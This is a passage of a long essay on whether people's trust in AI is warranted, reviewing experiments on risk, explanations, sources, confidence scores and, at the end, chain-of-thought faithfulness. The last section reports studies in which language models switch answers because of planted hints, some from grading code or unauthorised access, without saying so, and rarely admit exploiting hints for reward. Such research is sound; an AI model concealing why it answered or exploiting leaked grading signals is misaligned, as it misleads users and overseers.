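Shen accepts that interpretability has advantages of this kind. People can use it to find problems with little or no data, and it is particularly good at revealing weaknesses. If a model recognises photos of chocolate sauce by the spoons in them, people can predict that it will fail on photos without spoons. Finding good reasons in a model is less conclusive than finding bad ones, because even dozens of sensible features don't guarantee that the whole model will work.

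Shen also admits that looking at a model's reasoning can help when the contract is vague. Someone may see that a model is unfair before she can say which definition of fairness it violates. He would still prefer people to define the contract first and then build a model to meet it. This is reasonable advice for a bank ordering a credit-scoring model, but it doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain.

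Doctors used aspirin for many years before anyone knew how it worked, a well-known example of trust without understanding. Véliz and colleagues point out, however, that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. In Shen's argument, an AI system is similarly fixed, a program that always gives the same output for the same input. But if a vendor updates its credit-scoring model every month, a bank will be using a new version long before most of the loans approved with the old one have had time to default.

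## Experiments that change what is at stake

A loan officer has to answer for a loss of 10,000 if a borrower with a high score defaults, whether she trusted the score because of the reasoning behind it or because of its track record. Participants in experiments on trust in AI are usually paid the same fee whatever the system does. If trust requires risk, some of these experiments may be measuring something other than trust.

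### How much risk the experiments contain

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers in which people made decisions with help from an AI system. The researchers looked for three elements of trust: the person is vulnerable, expects a good outcome, and holds an attitude that may or may not lead to action. If a patient follows his doctor's advice to take a treatment that can only make him better, Vereschak and colleagues would say that he is confident in the advice, not that he trusts it.

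Only 22 of the 83 papers defined trust. They used 11 definitions, just three of which mentioned vulnerability. Twelve studies included nothing that could make a participant vulnerable.

Most researchers included a bad outcome, but usually an imaginary one. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 48 had virtual consequences, such as a simulated car accident or a loss of game points, and 20 had real ones. Money was at stake in 12 studies. In eight of those, participants could earn a bonus but could not lose anything they already had. In the other four, a wrong decision cost participants money.

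The datasets that researchers use to study explanations have a similar gap. Jacovi and colleagues considered only two or three of the ERASER datasets suitable for studying trust. The number is vague presumably because they set the threshold for a demanding task at around 774 words or word pieces, exactly the average length of the film reviews in one dataset. They also excluded three datasets because they knew of no harm that a wrong answer could cause. Both boundaries were rough judgements, but even with more generous ones, some tasks would still be quick for people to do by themselves and harmless if they went wrong.

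### Two kinds of risk

Researchers who do vary the risk have reported that higher risk lowers trust, raises it or makes no difference. Some of the confusion comes from mixing up two kinds of perceived risk, which Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker call *situational* and *relational*.

For the loan officer, situational risk rises if the bank starts making larger loans. Relational risk rises if she learns that the score often fails for the self-employed. In Coleman's condition, higher situational risk roughly corresponds to a larger loss *L*, and higher relational risk to a lower chance *p* that the system performs. One would expect her opinion of the score to depend on *p*, and her use of it to depend on both *p* and *L*.

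The two can be hard to separate in practice. A recession, for example, makes defaults more common and may also make the score less accurate. But most experiments mainly change one or the other.

### Raising the cost of a mistake

Psychologists at Humboldt University in Berlin used virtual reality to change the situation without changing the system. Their 65 participants played operators of a transmitter on another planet. Each had to walk along a ramp, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground, to reset a frozen "information cloud". They first had to work out from four instrument readings whether the atmosphere would damage the ramp and, if so, coat it with one of six protective alloys. If they made a mistake, the ramp began to crack. Unless they hurried back, it broke and they fell for a second and a half.

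Every participant had an automated assistant. Thirty-one had what engineers call information automation, which only narrowed the six harmful atmospheres down to three, so they still had to read the instruments to finish the diagnosis. The other 34 had decision automation, which named the exact atmosphere and the right alloy, so they could skip the readings. Neither assistant ever made a mistake. The researchers told participants only that their assistant was very reliable and that they should always verify its diagnosis.

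Participants found the high ramp riskier, but their ratings of trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the two heights. Even so, people with decision automation checked more of the readings at 70 metres than at half a metre. They still checked less than the group with information automation, by 0.94 standard deviations at half a metre and 0.69 at 70 metres. They also checked less as the experiment went on and the assistant kept being right, though the decline was much smaller at 70 metres.

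People can reasonably check an AI system more without trusting it less. If the loan officer believes that 5 per cent of high scorers default, a perfect review that costs 300 is worth paying for when a default costs 10,000, but not when it costs 1,000. Her opinion of the score is the same in both cases.

The Berlin experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about overreliance. The researchers excluded three people who had never checked a reading, and these were the participants who relied on the assistant most. Because the assistant was always right, the experiment also can't show whether the additional checks would have caught a real error.

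A fall in virtual reality doesn't injure anyone, so other researchers have put money at stake. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report to the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which 30 people received $50 each and then played a seven-minute air-defence game. Each participant controlled four drones that guarded one zone, while an autonomous teammate controlled four that guarded another. Participants who fell short of a target score lost $10 in the low-risk group and $40 in the high-risk group.

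Shaw treated interventions in the teammate's zone as a sign of low trust. The high-risk group intervened more, and fewer enemies got through, but its scores were not significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high and give themselves unnecessary work.

The scoring rules suggest another explanation. A participant earned 50 points if the teammate destroyed a red enemy in its own zone, but 30 if she did it herself, and she lost 30 if the enemy reached the protected area. Let *q* be the chance that the teammate succeeds. Assuming that she would certainly hit the target, leaving it to the teammate earns more points on average if

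50*q* − 30(1 − *q*) > 30,

which gives *q* > 0.75. The points for the other type of enemy give the same threshold. The money doesn't appear in the calculation, and since participants either kept the full amount or lost a fixed sum, both groups had the same reason to reach the target. The larger penalty did give people a reason to try harder. Some of the additional interventions may therefore have come from effort rather than from a lower opinion of the teammate.

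*The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation* (Satterfield, 2016), a dissertation that Shaw supervised, also compares trust in an autonomous teammate under low and high risk, probably in the same experiment. It reports mixed evidence that trust falls as risk rises. The evidence was clearer that people trusted the automation less if it had failed during their training, as Satterfield had predicted. Those failures changed what people knew about the system, while the money at stake changed only what a bad score would cost them.

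Sato and colleagues (2020) threatened participants with lost time instead. They warned one group, but not the other, that anyone who performed badly would have to repeat the experiment. The warned group perceived considerably more risk, but the warning had no overall effect on performance, how people divided their attention or how much they said they trusted the system. The warned group reported slightly more trust only when the workload was high. This is weak evidence that danger makes people more trusting, because the effect was small and appeared in only one condition.

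Higher stakes don't always make people rely on a system less. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that people followed an automated route planner less when a cover story described more dangerous roads. Lyons and Stokes (2012), however, found that people under a greater threat of attack leaned towards an automated tool over a human adviser. The human's advice may simply have looked bad, because he gave no reasons and, in the high-risk condition, his routes contradicted the records of past attacks.

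The alternatives to relying on the system also matter. The Berlin participants could read their instruments, which made the high ramp safer, but a driver lost in a snowstorm may have no such option.

### Changing the system as well as the situation

In *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) varied both kinds of risk in a driving experiment at the University of Michigan. They recruited 36 drivers for a simulated car that could stay in its lane and keep its speed but couldn't steer around a stopped vehicle. While the car drove, participants earned a point each time they found a Q among Os on a touchscreen. They lost 25 points for a collision or an emergency stop, and the best performers received a cash bonus.

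The researchers varied the situation by adding fog, which cut the distance at which drivers could see a stopped vehicle from about 1,000 feet to 500, and their time to react from 14 seconds to seven. They varied the system by making its collision warnings either always correct or correct 70 per cent of the time. They placed the unreliable system's false alarms on the second, third and fifth of ten encounters because earlier research suggested that early failures damage trust more than late ones. Every participant drove for about ten minutes in each of the four combinations.

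In preliminary results from 27 drivers, unreliable warnings reduced trust, while fog made little difference. Petersen and colleagues had expected fog to increase trust, reasoning that people who feel vulnerable are more inclined to rely on help.

The result fits the distinction between situational and relational risk, but the questionnaire made that result likely. Its questions were about whether the system was competent, predictable and dependable, and whether it did the job it was designed for. A driver who has just heard three false alarms should rate the system lower on these questions, but fog gives her no reason to change her ratings. A question about how willing she was to look away from the road might have produced a different result.

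The distinction explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. Ratings of trust mostly follow the system's reliability, while what people stand to lose from a mistake more often affects what they do. But the distinction doesn't explain why the people whom Sato and colleagues threatened with a repeat of the experiment hardly changed their behaviour, even though they felt more at risk. An hour of boredom may be too small a loss, or people may have doubted that the researchers would carry out the threat.

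### When people act on their trust

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) tested whether the stakes affect the connection between what people think of a system and what they do. They argue that trust can influence how much people depend on automation only if those people have a real choice and something at risk.

Chancey and colleagues varied how often a system made errors and what kind it made. They told one group, the high-risk group, that poor performance would make the experiment longer, without extra pay. They then used a mediation analysis to test whether the system's errors changed people's trust, and whether that change in trust affected how often they followed the system. They found this pattern in the high-risk group but not in the low-risk group.

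This is probably the most interesting result for the theory of trust. Coleman's condition implies that the officer's opinion of the score should affect her decisions only if a default would cost something, and the result resembles that pattern.

The evidence is still limited. A relationship can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even if it is about equally strong in both, so comparing the groups directly would be more convincing than testing each separately. Other experiments give mixed support. Bustamante (2009) did not vary risk and found that a system's errors affected behaviour, but found no sign that they did so through trust, as Chancey and colleagues would expect. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) found no sign of this either, even though their participants were paid according to performance and so had something to lose. Either the sums were too small or risk isn't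 enough to make people act on their trust.

### Who gets hurt

The risk in the experiments described so far falls mostly on the person using the system. At RWTH Aachen University, Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) studied harm to others in *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*. They asked 43 unpaid volunteers to decide how a package should travel through a warehouse, a city or a hospital. Each volunteer made 108 choices between an automated vehicle, which might have an accident, and manual delivery, which was always safe. The screen showed the vehicle's record, the profit from each option, and any people or valuable objects nearby.

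| What an accident could harm | Share of deliveries left to the automated vehicle |
|---|---|
| Only the vehicle itself | 64% |
| Other people's property | 73% |
| People | 36% |
| People and property | 42% |

People used the vehicle most when it could damage someone else's property, and less when it posed no threat, so more risk does not always mean less reliance. Participants said afterwards that they considered such damage negligible, but that no amount of money could justify injuring a person. That explains the low figures for personal injury, but not why a threat to property should make automation more attractive than no threat at all.

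The vehicle's record mattered even more than whether people were nearby. Volunteers chose the vehicle 27 per cent of the time when it had succeeded on 60 per cent of its trips, 45 per cent when it had succeeded on 80 per cent, and 89 per cent when it had never failed. People who believe that an accident won't happen have little reason to care how bad it would be, and volunteers still used a vehicle with a perfect record for about 80 per cent or more of deliveries when it could have hurt someone.

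Liehner and colleagues set the profit from manual delivery alternately 10 per cent above and 10 per cent below the average profit expected from the vehicle, so even a vehicle that never failed was the less profitable choice in roughly half of the cases. They suggest that less than full use of a perfect vehicle may be a sign of underreliance, but if anything, people used it more than the profits justified.

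The volunteers risked only a score and perhaps their conscience, and nobody was in danger. They typically took about four seconds per decision. The results give some evidence of which harms people consider acceptable. They give less evidence about trust in the sense of accepting harm to oneself, but they are relevant to the loan officer, whose mistakes also hurt applicants she wrongly rejects.

### Danger that everyone knows is fake

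Researchers can't ethically expose participants to serious harm, and participants know this. Vereschak and colleagues therefore doubt that a virtual accident makes anyone vulnerable. They cite a simulated emergency evacuation that participants rated 1.5 out of 7 for credibility. Someone who follows a robot towards a fake fire exit may do so out of curiosity rather than trust.

Virtual heights are probably more convincing. In earlier studies, they caused physical and psychological reactions similar to those at real heights, and one person left the Berlin experiment after first seeing the 70-metre drop. But the participants who stayed gave the high ramp only moderate risk ratings, which fell as they got used to it. People who do dangerous work get used to danger too, so this isn't necessarily a flaw. But an experiment of an hour or two can't show how careful those workers will be after a year.

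Participants who can lose real money don't have to pretend that something is at stake, but the sums are small and the researchers usually provide them. Losing $40 of a $50 gift is annoying, but hardly comparable to losing one's job over a series of bad loans. Larger losses probably have larger effects, but Vereschak and colleagues note that very large incentives can also put people under unhelpful pressure. They recommend that researchers who use virtual consequences at least measure how immersed participants felt.

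### Trust at half a metre

The Berlin results compare a smaller risk with a larger one, since half a metre is still a small drop, just as $10 is a small loss. People reported about as much trust near the ground as they did 70 metres up, but this isn't evidence that trust can exist without risk.

Even an experiment that removed all risk couldn't settle whether trust requires it. If participants said they trusted a system whose errors had no consequences, Vereschak and colleagues would say the questionnaire had measured confidence rather than trust. An experiment can show that stakes change people's ratings or behaviour, but it can't prove that trust without risk is impossible, because that depends on how trust is defined. The weaker claim, that people *need* trust only when something is at stake, is easier to test. Chancey and colleagues came closest to testing it when they compared how far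 trust guided behaviour in their two groups.

### From the simulator to the bank

None of these experiments used a language model. Their systems gave warnings, made diagnoses or delivered packages, and the participants could often check them quickly. In the Berlin experiment, confirming a harmful atmosphere took two instrument readings. A person who asks a chatbot whether she can break her lease might need a lawyer to check the answer. Higher stakes might lead her to pay for one, or to ask the chatbot again and feel reassured when it repeats itself. To test this, an experiment would have to let people lose something real if they accepted a wrong answer, and let them check the answer only by spending time or money.

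It would also have to deal with delay. Participants in most of the experiments that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed found out immediately whether they had decided correctly. One study made them wait a day and another made them wait weeks, which is still much less time than many loans take to default.

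## Experiments that show people a system's reasoning or its accuracy

Even if researchers found loan officers with real money to lose, and waited years to see which borrowers defaulted, a questionnaire would measure only how much the officers trusted the credit score, not whether that trust was warranted.

An officer who has studied the repayment records and a colleague who merely likes the charts could both rate their trust at 6 out of 7. Only a change in rating would tell them apart, so Jacovi and colleagues would alter the model and measure trust again.

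Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) concluded from an experiment, cited by Jacovi and colleagues, that even data scientists can develop unwarranted trust in models whose mathematics they partly understand.

A simpler design does not change the system and shows people a mixture of its right and wrong answers. Suppose they accept 80 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. If an explanation raises these figures to 90 and 70, people have become more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it raises only the figure for right answers, it has helped them tell the two apart. A trust rating might well go up by the same amount in both cases.

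### A formula in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. Over four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or all eight of the facts shown about each apartment, but everyone got essentially the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

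People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Jacovi and colleagues suggest this ability as a rough sign that users can anticipate a system. But these participants followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-fact model. Both groups would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model's figures instead of adjusting them.

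The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because the formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula could have noticed this, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see it. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people.

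In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. The fourth experiment tested a warning that some apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again did worse, but with it there was no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula overwhelmed people, who then overlooked the odd apartment. If so, transparency did harm only because it took up some of their attention.

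The formula was very useful to the researchers, who read it to work out where it would fail and designed the odd apartment accordingly. A bank could divide the work in the same way, with an analyst who reads the credit model and an officer who gets a warning when the model handles an applicant's type badly.

### Explanations against confidence scores

In most experiments on explanations, the comparison group sees only the system's answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used a stricter test by also showing the comparison group how confident the system was. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. The AI was right about 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law school questions, which was close to people's accuracy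 on their own.

For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words or sentences that supported the AI's answer, and for the law school questions they were short written arguments. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for those who also saw an explanation of the answer.

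These averages combine two effects that roughly cancelled out. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the law school questions when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help.

Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer, and they weren't significantly more accurate overall.

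A confidence score can summarise how often a system has been right, though it may look like part of the system's reasoning. The review model's raw confidence scores were a poor guide to its accuracy, so the researchers corrected them using other reviews whose answers they knew. After a good correction, a confidence of 80 per cent means that the model has been right in about 80 per cent of such cases, which an uncorrected score does not establish.

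In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, showing people a system's confidence scores brought their trust closer to its accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because even an accurate score didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

The loan officer has the same problem, but it matters less to her. In the review task, a right answer earned five cents and a wrong one earned nothing, so a participant with no opinion of her own should accept any answer that is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, whether the AI's confidence is 60 or 95 per cent. The officer needs a chance of repayment above 91 per cent, so she should lend at 95 per cent and refuse at 85, even though she can't tell which of the applicants at 95 per cent will default. Experiments in which both kinds of mistake cost the same probably understate how useful confidence scores are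 to a bank.

### Stated and observed accuracy

A single figure for overall accuracy is a cruder summary of a system's record. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach varied both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed. Both affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on what people then observed. This is close to the protocol of Jacovi and colleagues, since trust responded to a change in the model's performance.

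An overall accuracy figure can help people decide whether to use a system at all, but it doesn't show them which of its outputs are wrong. A loan officer who learns that 95 per cent of high-scoring applicants repay has a reason to approve more of them, including the ones who will default.

People may also draw conclusions from a very short record. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each review whether their answer was right. One participant stopped taking the AI's advice on book reviews after it led to two wrong answers. Another got several beer reviews wrong without help and then followed the AI every time. A system that is right 84 per cent of the time has about an even chance of making two or more mistakes in its first ten answers, so two mistakes are little reason to stop using it.

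### Language models that explain and cite

The explanations in the older experiments were highlighted words, formulas or arguments written by people, whereas language models write fluent paragraphs in support of nearly anything. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant, whose responses came from real language models, answered half correctly. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

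| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

People who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers sounded plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

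Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. Kim and colleagues don't report the difference between these two increases as significant. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, and they gave responses with explanations nearly the same average rating whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51).

Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference was significant. Some of the benefit probably came from people who read the sources, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had sources but did not open them. Those who clicked may already have been more careful. Even so, nearly two thirds of their answers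 in these cases were wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look better without giving anyone a way to discover the error.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In the one about Brazil, for example, Theta answered yes but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, so other features of those questions could account for some of the difference.

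Kim and colleagues use "explanation" for any details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. In a preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT. Many took its explanations as at least partly accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers, especially when it set out steps or cited sources. They may have believed they had grounds for intrinsic trust when they had only read a good argument for the answer.

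### Displayed reasoning steps

Some newer models write out a long chain of reasoning, often called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether these traces help people who can't solve a problem themselves. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. They assigned 25 people to each of five displays.

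| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people judged answers correctly 60.4 per cent of the time when they saw either the trace or the two-sided arguments, compared with 53.8 per cent when they saw only the answer. Those who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments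 really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

None of these differences is very secure, because each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements. Chance could easily produce the 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided arguments. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 15-point rise in right answers accepted with the trace, but with five displays to compare, one difference of that size isn't conclusive either.

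Participants said the trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 56.5 per cent of cases, the lowest figure for any kind of explanation. In those cases they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and were right 56 per cent of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36 per cent and were right 67 per cent of the time. A confusing trace seems to have worked as a warning, because the answers that followed one were more often wrong. Users could lose this warning if developers made traces more pleasant to read without making the models more accurate.

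Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in displayed reasoning. They showed each of 800 participants one picture and story, with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and its reasons. The reasoning was sound in some cases and contained a planted error in the others. The researchers asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

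| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Average trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| An important step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Participants noticed most contradictions and invented details, but they overlooked about 60 per cent of the missing steps. That is worrying because Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common flaw in six models' reasoning when nobody had tampered with it. Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to know what should have been there.

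Park and colleagues stress that people's trust followed their agreement with the verdict, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Ratings of trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.82. But trust also fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail, so participants didn't entirely ignore flaws. People who dislike a verdict may also look harder for errors, which would link disagreement, distrust and error reports even if nobody trusted the system blindly. Because the verdicts were moral ones, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people accept factually wrong answers.

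Confident wording in the reasoning, such as "without doubt", reduced the odds that a participant reported an error by about 40 per cent compared with neutral wording. Trust and agreement barely changed, so measuring trust alone would have missed this effect.

A language model's tone is a poor substitute for a tested confidence score. Palod and colleagues cite Miao Xiong and colleagues (2024), who found that language models asked to state their confidence were often overconfident, particularly on tasks that need specialised knowledge. They also cite Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models when they see the models' default explanations.

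Trust ratings can also change without a detectable change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in a language model's answers to questions about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one (a medium-sized effect), but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Several participants edited the model's answers very little because they were short of time, so they may have become more suspicious without having time to act on it. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest change in reliance.

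### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The best evidence is for showing people sources. In a fairly large experiment, sources were the only addition that significantly increased acceptance of right answers relative to wrong ones. They let people check an answer, so people have less need to trust the model. Sources don't fit neatly under either ground for trust, because they describe neither the model's reasoning nor its record.

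Showing a system's reasoning helps mainly when its mistakes are visible there, for example as a contradiction or a confusing trace. When the argument for a wrong answer is consistent and fluent, readers without expert knowledge see no sign of the error, and the argument often makes the answer more convincing. Confidence scores can show people which answers are riskier, but they don't help with wrong answers that receive high scores.

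The best display also depends on how often the system is right. The researchers arranged for Theta and DeepSeek R1 to be wrong half of the time, but users of a good model would see far fewer mistakes. Suppose Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. With sources alone, about 69 per cent of their final answers would have been correct, compared with 74 per cent with sources and an explanation. The explanation would have done more good than harm because there would have been many more right answers to accept.

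The cost of mistakes can reverse this. If each accepted right answer earned 1,000 and each accepted wrong answer cost 10,000, as with the bank's loans, people would lose an average of about 21 per question with sources alone and 50 with sources and an explanation. These figures are rough because people would probably accept more answers from a system that was usually right. Still, a display that suits trivia questions could be a bad choice for lending.

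*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust in AI, describes the results on explanations and trust as mixed and inconclusive. One reason it gives is that an explanation can expose a fault in the system, in which case trust should fall. Many researchers still assume that explanations should raise trust, and they pay more attention to people who trust a system too little than to those who trust it too much.

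Accuracy is a better outcome to measure, but the results there are also fairly discouraging. Bansal and colleagues list earlier experiments in which people became more accurate with an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone was more accurate still. In one on nutrition, people were right 46 per cent of the time alone and 74 per cent with help, while the AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time. In Bansal and colleagues' own experiments, people working with the AI were more accurate than the AI alone, but they did just as well when they saw only its confidence score, without explanations. More recently, Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to improve people's reliance on advice from language models. According to Palod and colleagues, these reduced overreliance but didn't make reliance more appropriate, as happens when people become warier of right and wrong answers alike.

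Hardly anyone in these experiments had much to lose, because even people who were offered a bonus kept what they already had if they missed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid each participant a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, Kim and colleagues paid $3.75, and Park and colleagues paid by the hour. Palod and colleagues offered a bonus of up to $2. Bansal and colleagues designed their bonus more carefully, so that people couldn't earn it just by copying the AI. They paid five cents for each correct review and an extra 50 cents to anyone who got more than 90 per cent right, while the AI was right 84 per cent of the time.

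Higher stakes would probably make displays more useful when people can check what they are shown. In the Berlin experiment with the virtual ramp, people who had a full diagnosis from the machine checked more of their instruments when they could fall further. People who could lose money on a wrong answer might likewise open more links to sources, and the sources would then help more than they did in an experiment where most people never clicked. But even careful readers with a lot at stake can't check a crucial step that an explanation leaves out.

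## Tests of the models: stated reasoning and evaluation results

Researchers can test whether a model's explanations leave out important steps without having to recruit users. They can change something that affects the model's answer and check whether its stated reasoning mentions the change. They can also examine a test to see what a good result on it means. Suppose the loan officer now works with a language model that writes an assessment of each applicant. She might trust it because of its stated reasons, which assumes that they are the real reasons for its assessment, or because of its test results, which assumes that a model that passes the tests will also do well at her branch.

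Many researchers make the first assumption. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed a year of papers that used chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer. They estimated that nearly a quarter of these papers treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

### Planting a hint

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their method has four steps:

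1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, because the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the model acknowledges in its reasoning that it used the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of cases kept in step 3 that contain an acknowledgement. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. The researchers then add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model answers C. If its explanation for C mentions only chemistry, it leaves out the reason the answer changed.

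The six kinds of hint were an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had given the answer before, a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata, grading code that revealed the expected answer, and information from unauthorised access to a system.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

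The design is clever because the researchers don't have to know how the model works. They know one cause of its answer because they introduced it, but the result covers only that cause.

### Three figures for one model

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

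In Young's tests, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of cases, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had reported. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) had already found a rate of 59 per cent. To explain his higher rate, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that he defined acknowledgement more broadly.

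The definition matters a great deal. Young judged the same responses in two ways. In one, a language model decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three language models judged only the responses where it found none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to one language model | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
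|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models were fairly unlikely to disclose that they had followed the professor's hint when measured by one method, but the other method found that they disclosed this hint more than any other. Much of the difference may arise because a model can mention the hint without admitting that it followed it, as when it writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out".

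A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless readers know which hints and judging method produced it. Comparisons within one experiment are more informative. For example, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek's ordinary model described the hint's influence 7 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for R1, which DeepSeek had trained to reason at length.

The loan officer may also see less than the researchers did, because models like R1 write their reasoning separately from the answer they give the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint. In 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used none of them in its 819 answers. The search probably miscounted some passages as acknowledgements, because a long piece of reasoning can easily contain words like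 "consistent" or "source" by accident. But an officer who reads only the answer clearly has less to go on.

### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

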